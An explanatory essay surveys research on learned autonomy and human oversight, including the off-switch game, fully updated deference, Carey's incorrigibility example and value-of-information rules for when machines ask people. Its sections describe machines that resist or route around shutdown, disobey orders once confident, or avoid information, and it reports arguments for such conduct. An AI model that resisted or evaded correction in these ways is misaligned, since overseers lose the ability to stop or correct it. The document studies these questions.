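# Whether learned autonomy erodes human oversight as a system grows more confident

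## What it means for autonomy to be learned and for oversight to erode

In learned autonomy, a machine learns from people's approvals, refusals and overrides how much it may do without them. Researchers have designed planners of this kind for delivery robots and self-driving cars. As the machine learns, it needs people less often, as intended. It is harder to say whether people also lose some control over it, partly because "losing control" can mean several different things.

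*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes a robot that delivers packages to offices on a university campus. It can detect crosswalks but must ask for approval or supervision before crossing one. If it asks at the same crosswalk every morning for a term and the operator always says yes, a robot that learns from those answers comes to predict the yes. Each request takes both sides some time, so if the rules allow it, the robot will sooner or later stop asking and cross. But the robot judges a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while the operator may be going by the visibility, the time of day or the weather.

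Oversight is a person's ability to see what a machine is doing or is about to do, and to stop or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also describes oversight as monitoring and intervening, and adds that people take it on deliberately, to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By this definition, someone who intervenes by chance, such as a passer-by who shouts at a robot, is not overseeing it.

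A machine defers when it could act at once but instead proposes the action and lets a person decide. A robot that stops at the kerb and sends a request to cross is deferring. A robot that crosses without asking while an operator watches on a screen, with a stop button within reach, is not deferring, although the operator still has oversight of it.

A system can operate between asking a human every time and never asking. A level of autonomy is a mode of operation defined by the human involvement it requires, and Basich and colleagues use four levels.

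| Level | What happens at the crosswalk | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | A person steers the robot across, or carries the package | Everything |
| Approval before each action | The robot waits at the kerb; it crosses after a yes and stays put after a no | Answer every request |
| Supervision with override | The robot crosses without asking | Watch, and take over if something looks wrong |
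| No human involvement | The robot crosses without asking | Nothing |

The last row needs a qualification. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a later and longer account, allows that a person who can take over may still be present at the highest level. That level does not require anyone to be there, but it does not remove the stop button.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from approval to supervision differs in kind from the others on this list. When a learning system takes this step, the operator's inaction permits what it would previously have prevented. Under an approval rule, the robot stays on the kerb if she does nothing, whereas under supervision it crosses. A distracted operator therefore delays a package under approval but could allow a collision under supervision.

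A machine's skill does not determine its level of autonomy. For software agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a scale of five user roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and treats the choice among them as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. In a system with learned autonomy, the developer has handed part of that decision to a learning procedure, so the level can rise during use without anyone deciding to raise it.

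### Three meanings of erosion

In its plainest sense, "erosion" means that the machine consults people less often. One can measure this by counting requests per delivery, in a simulation or in the logs of a working system. The designers also intend it; Basich and colleagues say they want to "reduce unnecessary reliance on humans".

A system can consult people less often without being overseen less. Baum and Laux consider a person who watches a system and deliberately does not intervene. Her watching has no causal effect on the action she allows, but it still matters because she would have prevented a defective one. People can also exercise control in advance. No human can react in time to an autonomous car's emergency braking, but a human can adjust the sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand, inspect how the car behaves, and adjust them again. The campus could likewise forbid the robot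 to cross after dark and let it cross on its own in daylight. This kind of control affects later crossings but cannot stop one in progress, so it complements a stop button rather than replacing it.

Erosion can also mean that the machine loses its reason to defer. It has a reason, in the narrow sense used here, when proposing an action and waiting scores higher by its own objective than acting or giving up. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple model in which this advantage shrinks as the machine grows more certain of what the person wants. This kind of erosion is hard to detect from logs, since a machine that asks only because a rule requires it sends the same requests as one that scores higher by asking. Their behaviour differs only if the rule is removed or the machine finds a way around it. The evidence therefore comes mostly from mathematical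 models, where researchers can write down the objective and work out its consequences.

The remaining possibility is that a person keeps the right to step in, and even the button, but loses the ability to step in well. Gaube and colleagues say that intervening requires recognising when action is needed and having the control to carry it out, and that taking over safely from a failing system also requires awareness of the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a longer list of conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to affect what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, enough self-control (so she can't be exhausted or drunk), and the intention to do the job properly. At the crosswalk, the power to affect what happens depends mostly on engineering, and it can survive years of disuse if someone maintains the radio link. Knowledge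 and attention are less certain to last, since an operator who has not looked closely at a crossing for months may no longer know which corner is blind. Only studies of people can establish whether and how fast this happens.

Consultation can fall without either of the other changes. On one campus, a robot might stop asking on clear mornings while its operator still has live video and a working stop button, and takes manual control for an hour each week to stay in practice. The robot's objective might also still make asking worthwhile whenever the crossing looks odd. This operator hears from the robot far less but has lost very little oversight. On another campus, a robot might ask at every crossing while the operator taps "approve" without looking up, so that no oversight remains despite constant consultation. We therefore can't tell from the number of requests alone which campus has kept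 its oversight.

### Confidence about the task and confidence about people's wishes

The phrase "a more confident system" is also ambiguous, because a system can be confident that it is able to do something or confident that people want it done. The delivery robot might be nearly certain that it can reach the far kerb before the next car arrives, but have no idea whether the university wants it pushing through the crowd between lectures. Or it might know that everyone wants the package delivered and nobody hurt, but be unable to tell whether the dark patch ahead is a shadow or a hole.

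Engineers have for some time separated a system's confidence that it understands the user from its confidence in its own machinery. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) breaks a vehicle's confidence in itself into several factors, including how well it has understood the user's intent and whether its models represent the real world well enough.

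Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates an agent's confidence in its actions from its uncertainty about the user's request. The agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. At every step, each agent reports its "action confidence", which is how confident it is that the chosen action moves the task forward given its present understanding of the task, and its "request uncertainty", which is its estimate of how much the user has left unsaid. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has forty similar shirts, which calls for care, or because the user named neither size nor colour, which calls for a question. The agent asks whenever request uncertainty passes a set threshold, however high its action confidence.

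The distinction matters for erosion because a result about one kind of confidence may not hold for the other. The off-switch game concerns uncertainty about what the person wants. A robot that learns from approvals gets a more mixed signal, because the operator may say yes when the road is clear, when she is in a hurry for the package, or when she has come to trust the robot. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues are planners that learn from such feedback what level of autonomy to use where. They don't need to distinguish these reasons to predict what the operator will do.

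Even a robot that knows exactly what its user wants may still need her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might lack a fact she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. Basich and colleagues (2022) give physical examples, such as sensors that miss black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog.

### What a question is worth

Arguments about when a machine should ask use two ideas from decision theory. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The value of information is how much one expects an answer to improve the choice that follows, before knowing what the answer is.

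Suppose a safe crossing scores 10 points, a collision loses 100, and staying on the kerb scores 0. A parked van blocks the robot's view, and the robot estimates a 5% chance that a car is behind the van. The operator has a camera on the other side of the van and will refuse to let the robot cross if she sees a car.

Cross without asking: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Ask first: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

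Asking first is worth 5 points more than crossing alone. If the time and bother of asking take away 1 point from the operator and the robot combined, the robot should ask. If the robot's estimate of the danger then falls to 0.1%, say after a term of uneventful crossings, crossing alone is worth 9.89 points and asking first is worth 9.99, before subtracting the time and bother. Asking now gains only 0.1 points and still takes away 1, so the robot should cross without asking.

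Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put the same reasoning in general form for agents that talk with users. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible state θ of the user's goals, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a in that state. The expected utility of an action is the sum of b(θ) × U(θ, a) over all states, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action available. The value of a question is the expected V after the user answers, minus the current V(b). The agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user.

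Unlike "ask when confidence is low", this kind of rule takes the stakes into account. If the danger stays at 0.1% but a collision loses the robot 2,000 points, asking is worth 2 points, so the robot should ask even though it is 99.9% sure. With a fixed confidence threshold of 99%, it would cross without asking.

Whether a robot should ask before acting also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) count the expected benefit of a later correction as part of the value of acting now. If the robot brings a package to the wrong office, someone can redirect it, so asking first may not have been worth the trouble, but nobody can correct a collision that way.

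The value of asking also depends on the person who answers. If the operator approves everything without looking, asking first is worth 4.5, the same as crossing alone, so the question adds nothing. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the system believes, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. The kinds of erosion can therefore reinforce one another, because the machine loses its reason to consult an operator who stops paying attention.

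### Which interruptions are needless

A system often improves by asking its user fewer questions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an uncertain robot as choosing between acting, looking again and asking for help, and observes that a robot which asks at every drop in confidence defeats the purpose of its autonomy. Too many questions can also damage oversight. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Dropping the pointless requests may leave users with more attention for the rest.

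The dispute is over which requests for approval are pointless. A term of approvals on clear mornings is good evidence that another request on a clear morning would waste the operator's time. But on the first foggy morning, a robot that counts only nearby vehicles can't detect the difference. It still estimates the danger at 0.1% and the value of asking at a tenth of a point. If the real danger in fog is 5%, asking is worth 5 points, and the robot can't work that out from a vehicle count. Whether learned autonomy erodes oversight depends largely on whether a system that has learned from ordinary approvals to need people less will still consult them when a situation is rare or unfamiliar, or when a mistake would do great harm, and on whether those people will be ready if it does.

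## Theory: why an uncertain machine has a reason to defer

A delivery robot may ask before crossing only because a rule requires it to. In the off-switch game, the machine is free to ignore people, so it asks only when asking scores higher by its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the game while AI researchers were arguing about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Some thought it would not, unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the paper, had pointed out that a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running. "The Off-Switch Game" examines what changes when the machine is unsure what the goal is.

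### How the game works

A human and a machine play a one-round game in which the machine moves first. It can bypass the human and take a given action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. U is the action's value to the human, where 0 is the value of nothing happening.

| The machine's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the machine off |
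|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, because the machine's only goal is to benefit the human. The human knows U. The machine has a belief about U, which is a probability distribution over U's possible values.

The machine gets to decide whether the human has a say because the aim is to measure its incentive to accept oversight, and that requires giving it an option without oversight. Hadfield-Menell explained this in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

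The incentive is written Δ:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action when it is worth U to her, and E is the average over the machine's belief about U. The first term is the expected value of proposing the action and waiting, since the machine gets U if she allows it and 0 if she doesn't. The second term is the most the machine can expect on its own, which is the average worth of the action or, if that average is negative, the 0 it gets by switching itself off. When Δ is positive, the machine defers. When Δ is negative, it acts alone if the action's average worth is positive and otherwise switches itself off.

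Δ can be positive only if the human's answer depends on U. Suppose lightning, instead of a person, sometimes switches the machine off. Waiting is then worth a fraction of E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0. A switch-off by a person, however, is evidence that the action was bad. Most AI planning ignores such evidence. If a machine can never learn more about its objective, it does equally well by replacing the possible values of U with their average. This shortcut fails once the machine can ask someone who knows U.

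### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, a software assistant, could book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, but doesn't know how much she would like it. Its belief about the booking's value to her is spread evenly from −40 to 60, so it gives a 60% chance to her liking the hotel, with an average gain of 30 if she does.

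Book at once: (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10

Ask first: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking is worth 8 more than booking, entirely because Alice would stop the bad bookings. A booking has a 40% chance of being bad, and a bad one loses 20 on average.

Now suppose Rob is more confident, and its belief is spread evenly from −10 to 90, so it sees a 90% chance that Alice will like the hotel.

Book at once: (−10 + 90) / 2 = 40

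Ask first: 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5

Asking is still better, but by only half a unit. Rob's belief still spans 100 units, but less of that range lies below zero, where Alice's refusal would do some good.

Neither Russell nor Neth includes a penalty for asking. If asking tries Alice's patience and so lowers the payoff by 1 unit, the unsure Rob gets 17 from asking and 10 from booking, so it still asks. The confident Rob gets 39.5 from asking and 40 from booking, so it books without asking.

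Mistakes have a similar effect. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself, and calculates that the confident Rob should stop asking once the chance of this passes about 1.2%. He does not calculate a threshold for the unsure Rob, but the same method applies. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong, whichever answer is right. When the answer is wrong, Rob books only the hotels Alice would dislike.

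Unsure Rob, asking: (1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e

Confident Rob, asking: (1 − e) × 40.5 + e × (−0.5) = 40.5 − 41e

The unsure Rob should ask as long as 18 − 26e is more than 10, which holds for error rates below about 31%. With an error rate of 5%, asking is worth 16.7 to the unsure Rob, more than the 10 from booking. At the same error rate, asking is worth 38.45 to the confident Rob, less than the 40 from booking. Because Alice is equally reliable in both cases, the difference comes only from Rob's belief about the hotel.

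Asking can be worse than not asking, even though free information normally can't hurt. Neth's explanation is that deferring requires Rob to follow the answer as well as hear it, even when Rob has good grounds to think the answer is a mistake.

### The theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first treat a perfectly rational human, one who allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. For her, Theorem 1 gives

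Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

The first quantity in the brackets is the machine's expected gain from cases where the action is good, and the second is its expected loss from cases where the action is bad. For the unsure Rob they are 18 and 8, and for the confident Rob 40.5 and 0.5. Neither can be negative, so with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better.

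Rob has a reason to defer only if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If its belief ran evenly from 10 to 90, it would be very unsure how much Alice would like the hotel, but Δ would be 0, because every value in that range is positive and her answer would not change the booking.

A high probability of being right also does not make Δ small by itself. Even a small risk can make asking worthwhile if the result would be bad enough, as with the delivery robot and a serious collision.

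Corollary 1 covers a machine that is certain of the value of U. Δ then equals −|U| times the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. Δ is negative if she sometimes decides wrongly and 0 if she never does, in which case deferring is as good as any other option.

Real people fall between these cases, as do real machines. For a person who sometimes errs, the authors use a model called noisy rationality, in which mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is:

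π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her answers approach coin flips. With β = 10, she approves a hotel worth 5 to her about 62% of the time and a hotel worth 50 more than 99% of the time.

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the machine's belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

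Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is the event of a correction, in which the human overrules what the machine would have done on its own. The term |μ| · Pr(C) is what the machine would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The other term is what it expects to gain because corrections depend on how good the action is for her. It is the machine's uncertainty, σ², times E[π′], the average rate at which her probability of approving rises as the action improves for her. E[π′] is small if her answers are close to random. It is also small if she gives nearly the same answer every time, so the machine has little reason to ask someone whose answers it can predict.

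For a noisily rational person, the formula implies that the machine should defer when σ² is greater than 2|μ|β, and the paper plots the boundary as a curve. This means the machine defers when the human's odds of judging an action correctly are better than its own. If μ is positive, a gain of size t is exp(2μt/σ²) times as likely as a loss of the same size under the machine's belief, while the human is exp(t/β) times as likely to judge an action of that size correctly as incorrectly.

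The table gives Δ for a machine that expects an action to be worth 10, as it grows more certain.

| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Δ if the human never errs | Δ if the human errs with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | −0.98 |

As the machine grows more confident, the value of asking a human with perfect judgment falls almost a hundredfold but stays positive. When the human's judgment is imperfect, asking goes from clearly better than not asking to clearly worse, even though the human is just as reliable as before.

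This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so nobody would want it to offer the child an off switch. In the formula, σ is small and β is large, so Δ is negative and the car drives on. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

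### When the machine is certain

In the off-switch game, whether a machine has reason to defer depends on the human as well as on the machine's uncertainty. People often leave out the human when they summarise the game, saying that a machine accepts oversight while it is uncertain and resists once it is certain. If she is perfectly rational and asking takes no time or effort, deferring is never the worse choice, however certain the machine is. An assistant certain that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice, and that she will answer correctly, expects 40 whether it books or asks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 essay by Freedman and Gleave, describes such a machine as "ambivalent".

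A machine that is certain no longer strictly prefers to ask. A designer could still program it to ask whenever asking and acting alone tie, and by the machine's own estimate this would lose nothing. It could also help a great deal, since Alice might refuse a hotel that the machine was wrongly certain about. But any chance of human error, or any drawback to asking, would break the tie in favour of acting alone.

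*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves each of these cases in a version of the game where the machine first learns what the human wants from a list of her past choices. In the running example, she chooses between risottos with different amounts of butter.

| | The machine is uncertain | The machine is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational human, asking is free | Deferring is always best | Deferring ties with the best alternative |
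| Human who sometimes errs, asking is free | Depends on the balance of the two | Deferring is never best |
| Perfectly rational human, asking has a cost | Depends on the balance of the two | Deferring is never best |

All of this assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, even a perfectly rational human may not always get the final say.

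The machine in these results can be certain and still be wrong. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw 30 choices by an error-prone human and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. They tested four ways of learning from the choices. With the three that tracked how uncertain the estimate was, the machine sometimes deferred. The fourth kept only the single most likely estimate of the human's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, and the machine never deferred, although the same 30 noisy choices gave it no better grounds for certainty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build such machines on models without a measure of uncertainty, and that people who value the off switch should not penalise the machine's communication with them.

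### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Theorem 2 depends on a bell-shaped belief and on one particular kind of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and reduce the machine's choice to five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, the average gain if it is good
- L, the average loss if it is bad
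- r, the chance that the human allows a good action
- q, the chance that she stops a bad one

Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Asking is worth prG − (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Subtracting one from the other, acting beats asking when

p(1 − r)G > (1 − p)qL

The left side is the value lost when the human stops good actions, and the right side is the loss she prevents by stopping bad ones. Her mistaken approvals don't appear, because the machine would have made those bad bookings without her. An operator who approves everything therefore only makes asking pointless, as at the crosswalk, but one who is slightly too cautious can give the machine a reason to avoid her. Suppose Alice catches every bad hotel but turns down one good hotel in fifty by mistake. For the confident Rob, her mistaken refusals lose 0.9 × 0.02 × 45 = 0.81, and her correct ones save only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so it books without asking.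 For the unsure Rob the figures are 0.36 and 8, so it asks.

As p approaches 1, the expected loss from the human's mistaken refusals grows, and the expected benefit of her stopping bad actions shrinks to zero. If she mistakenly refuses good actions at a steady rate, the loss will eventually exceed the benefit, at a value of p that depends on the stakes. Suppose she stops 90% of bad actions and allows 98% of good ones. If gains and losses are the same size, the machine should stop asking her once p exceeds about 97.8%. If a bad action loses a hundred times what a good one gains, it should keep asking until p reaches about 99.98%.

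Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they present the five numbers as enough for any pattern of human error. The numbers are exact if the human is as likely to be wrong about a large gain or loss as about a small one. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes on close calls, where they matter least, so her average error rates make her look like a worse overseer than she is. Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the model treats an erring human as someone trying to minimise her own welfare. This matters less than it seems to, because with only two options, a mistake and a deliberately bad choice have the same result.

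### Usefulness against correctability

Doubt gives a machine a reason to defer, so a designer might consider adding some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this idea with a hypothetical designer who builds a machine for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research what customers tend to want, and the machine will get a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She can program the machine to treat the signal as noisier than it is, which leaves it less certain than the evidence warrants.

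The extra doubt raises Δ but makes the machine less useful. Its average value to customers is highest when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence justifies, and falls as the designer adds more. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from, because a human who can only approve or refuse a proposal can't make up for poor proposals. An assistant choosing among twenty hotels with no information about Alice's taste will mostly propose ones she refuses. The paper concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, and predicts that preserving human oversight will become harder as decisions become more complex.

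*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an ineffective household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. Freedman and Gleave prefer one that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as it expects to be.

A machine that learns moves along this trade-off without a designer adjusting anything. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a human gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot either follows it or does something it estimates is better for her. Here the human speaks first, so the measure is how often the robot obeys. The paper proves that, unless she is perfectly rational, a robot that learns her preferences correctly can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

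They also simulated the process with ten possible actions at each step. The robot inferred her preferences by choosing those that made her past orders most likely, a method that leads it to follow almost any first order. As orders accumulated, it obeyed less and less, until it followed her only when her order was the best one available. Meanwhile, it came to produce more value for her than a blindly obedient robot. The more errors she made, the more value disobedience eventually added, though her errors also slowed the robot's learning.

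These results depend on the robot having the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues think a real robot's model will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

Hadfield-Menell, who worked on both papers, told Filan that waiting for a human can be the worse choice even when that human is a competent adult. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car needs time to work out what is going on, and meanwhile may drive worse than the car would. He also said that people would not need an off switch if the designer had set up the learning correctly and the machine's uncertainty had truly gone. Critics reply that a machine may learn everything it can and still be wrong, which they call the problem of fully updated deference.

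## Theory: objections to resting deference on uncertainty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, raised the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that a machine that is unsure what people want has a better option than deferring to them. It can stay on, learn what they want, and then act without them.

### Learning first and acting alone

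Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. That is strong evidence against blue paperclips, so the machine now assigns about 50% probability to each of the other two options.

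Suppose people value a world run on the right theory at 100 and a world run on the wrong one at 0. If they switch the machine off, they pursue their own goals less efficiently, an outcome they value at 60.

| What the machine does next | Expected value to people, by the machine's estimate |
|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips, or yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 60 |
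| Stays on, finds out which theory is right, then acts | 100 |

With only the first three options, the machine would let the programmer switch it off because, as in the off-switch game, people know something it doesn't. MIRI's researchers point to the fourth option. If the machine can find out what people know, it no longer needs them to act on that knowledge.

The machine would avoid the switch even before it had learned anything. Let q be the probability that it will find out which theory is right. If it fails, it can still switch itself off and leave people with 60, so staying on is worth 100q + 60(1 − q). That is more than 60 for any q above zero, as long as the machine does no harm while it learns. The machine is still very uncertain, but it expects that it may learn the answer later, and it can only use what it learns if it is still running. A designer therefore can't count on the early,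 uncertain period being safe.

The off-switch game leaves out the option of staying on to observe, because it lasts one round and the machine can learn only by proposing its action. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the game's result covers it. If observing might do harm, perhaps because the machine is blocking a railway line, he argued that the machine can't be sure people would allow it, so it should propose observing and wait. He asked what the issue would be if observing were certain to be harmless.

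The difficulty is how the machine interprets the programmer's lunge. Under both of its remaining theories, people get 60 by switching it off and 100 by leaving it on. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would have to conclude that its theories were wrong, but one that allows for human error can keep them and treat the lunge as a mistake.

### Whether deference should end

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that switching the machine off may be a mistake. If people do want red paperclips, the programmer loses them 40 points by switching it off, and the machine helps them by staying on. Nobody wants a self-driving car to obey a toddler, and a machine that has truly learned what people want is in a similar position with adults. On this view, the argument is a weak objection to uncertainty itself. It works only if all of the machine's theories are wrong, and then the fault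 lies in the beliefs its designers gave it, which would ruin most other methods too. Some defenders add that real machines may not come close to learning everything for a long time, and that their uncertainty is useful until then.

This is a good reply if the machine's list of theories includes the truth, but people want an off switch mainly in case it doesn't. Suppose they would hate a world full of paperclips of any colour and value it at −100. No theory on the machine's list allows for that. The machine asks about colours, hears "red", and expects 100 from an outcome that is worth −100 to them. Designers make a machine uncertain because they can't write down the right goal, but in this case the uncertainty protects people only if the designers wrote down a list that contains that goal.

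Russell thinks a sensible designer would never give the truth zero probability. He added that if a machine's theories excluded the exact truth but included one that was 0.1% off, people would still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get by their own efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a machine stops looking for evidence when more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now state to leave the machine's best estimate far from human values. He argued that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that acts well on its own but that people couldn't correct if one line of the code were wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, they disagree about whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

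Russell's 0.1% measures how much worse the results are, and a small error in a machine's beliefs can lead to much worse results. But his opponents also can't assume that the machine will finish learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that someone's choice can leave a machine unsure of her goal even if she chooses perfectly, because the same choice may suit two goals. If Alice wants to be near the station, one hotel suits her. If she wants a pool, that hotel and one other suit her equally well. A machine that starts at 50% for each goal and sees her choose the station hotel should move only to two-thirds for the station. Benavoli and colleagues also note, in their risotto example, that choices reveal the order in which someone ranks the recipes but not how much better one is than the next. Such doubts keep a machine deferring only if it expects a person's answer to settle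 them. If it expects no further evidence, it acts on its average estimate.

### Wrong models of the person

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot learns from orders but has the wrong list of things its user might care about, it never follows an order that no preference on its list would make best. For example, suppose a delivery robot's model of its operator includes only speed. In that model she either likes speed or dislikes it, so the best pace is always the fastest or the slowest. If she orders a medium pace because the package is fragile but urgent, the robot will not follow the order, even if it is her first, because it cannot represent her reason.

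In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked a relevant feature were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a more complex model than it seems to need. They also suggest a way to detect a missing feature. The simulated robots should follow almost any first order, so one that would repeatedly disobey first orders is probably missing something from its model and should fall back on obedience.

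These robots keep a single best estimate with no measure of doubt, like the machine that never deferred in the simulations of Benavoli and colleagues. The two results are compatible. A robot without doubt may still obey a person who speaks first, because her order shapes its estimate, but it has no reason to ask her anything. Benavoli and colleagues add that their result depends only on the machine having no uncertainty in its estimate, not on whether the estimate is right.

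Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage one programming error can do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a human, and a risky one whose value depends on which of two equally likely preferences she has. Only she knows which. In one machine in ten, a sign error makes the machine count the risky action's possible loss as a gain.

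| | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine scores it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty machine is uncertain about her preferences, as the off-switch game recommends. But it scores the risky action higher under both possibilities, so no order from her can change its choice. One game in twenty ends with a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it either.

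Carey then gives the machine a fixed rule to shut down when ordered, whatever it estimates. The human can order the safe action and, if the machine ignores her, order it to shut down. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. The rule fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids where the switch works, because the faulty machine expects to gain by taking that route.

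Carey considers two repairs. If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and nobody benefits. If shutting down earns exactly what the machine would have expected from continuing, it has no reason to resist at the switch, but it may still avoid reaching the switch. It will take a detour if that gains it even a little reward, and will stay where people can stop it if the detour would lose it a little. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertainty are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", since people need the button most when the designers have made a mistake.

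### Machines that avoid information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The result of the off-switch game resembles this theorem. Neth also questions whether the theorem would apply to real machines, because it assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and engineers may want cautious machines to follow them. Suppose Rob can read Alice's old hotel reviews for free. A booking is worth 10 if she likes the hotel and −10 if she doesn't. There is a 40% chance that the reviews are encouraging, in which case she has a 75% chance of liking the hotel. If they are discouraging, Rob won't book. A cautious Rob might value a plan by starting with the value of its worst outcome, then adding each possible improvement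 multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

After encouraging reviews, book: −10 + 0.75² × 20 = 1.25

Before reading, plan to book if they are encouraging: −10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.3² × 10 = −1

Don't read and don't book: 0

Rob foresees that encouraging reviews would lead it to book, and before reading them it rates that plan worse than doing nothing, so it leaves them unread. A Rob that maximised expected value would read the reviews, since the plan is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average.

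A capable machine would also know that its updating might go wrong, because exact updating can take more computation than a real machine has. Neth argues that if it gives any probability to such errors, it should turn down free information in some situations.

These objections don't apply if Alice's answers are always right and take effect automatically. Rob then ends up with the better of booking and not booking, whatever the hotel is worth to her, so neither caution nor self-doubt gives it a reason to avoid asking. Neth accepts that the two kinds of failure occur in different set-ups. Misleading answers deter Rob only if it has to follow them. If Rob can decide for itself after hearing the answer, it may avoid hearing it, or hear it and ignore it. With a 2% error rate, the confident Rob would book whatever Alice answered, so it expects 40 whether it hears her answer before choosing or books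 without asking.

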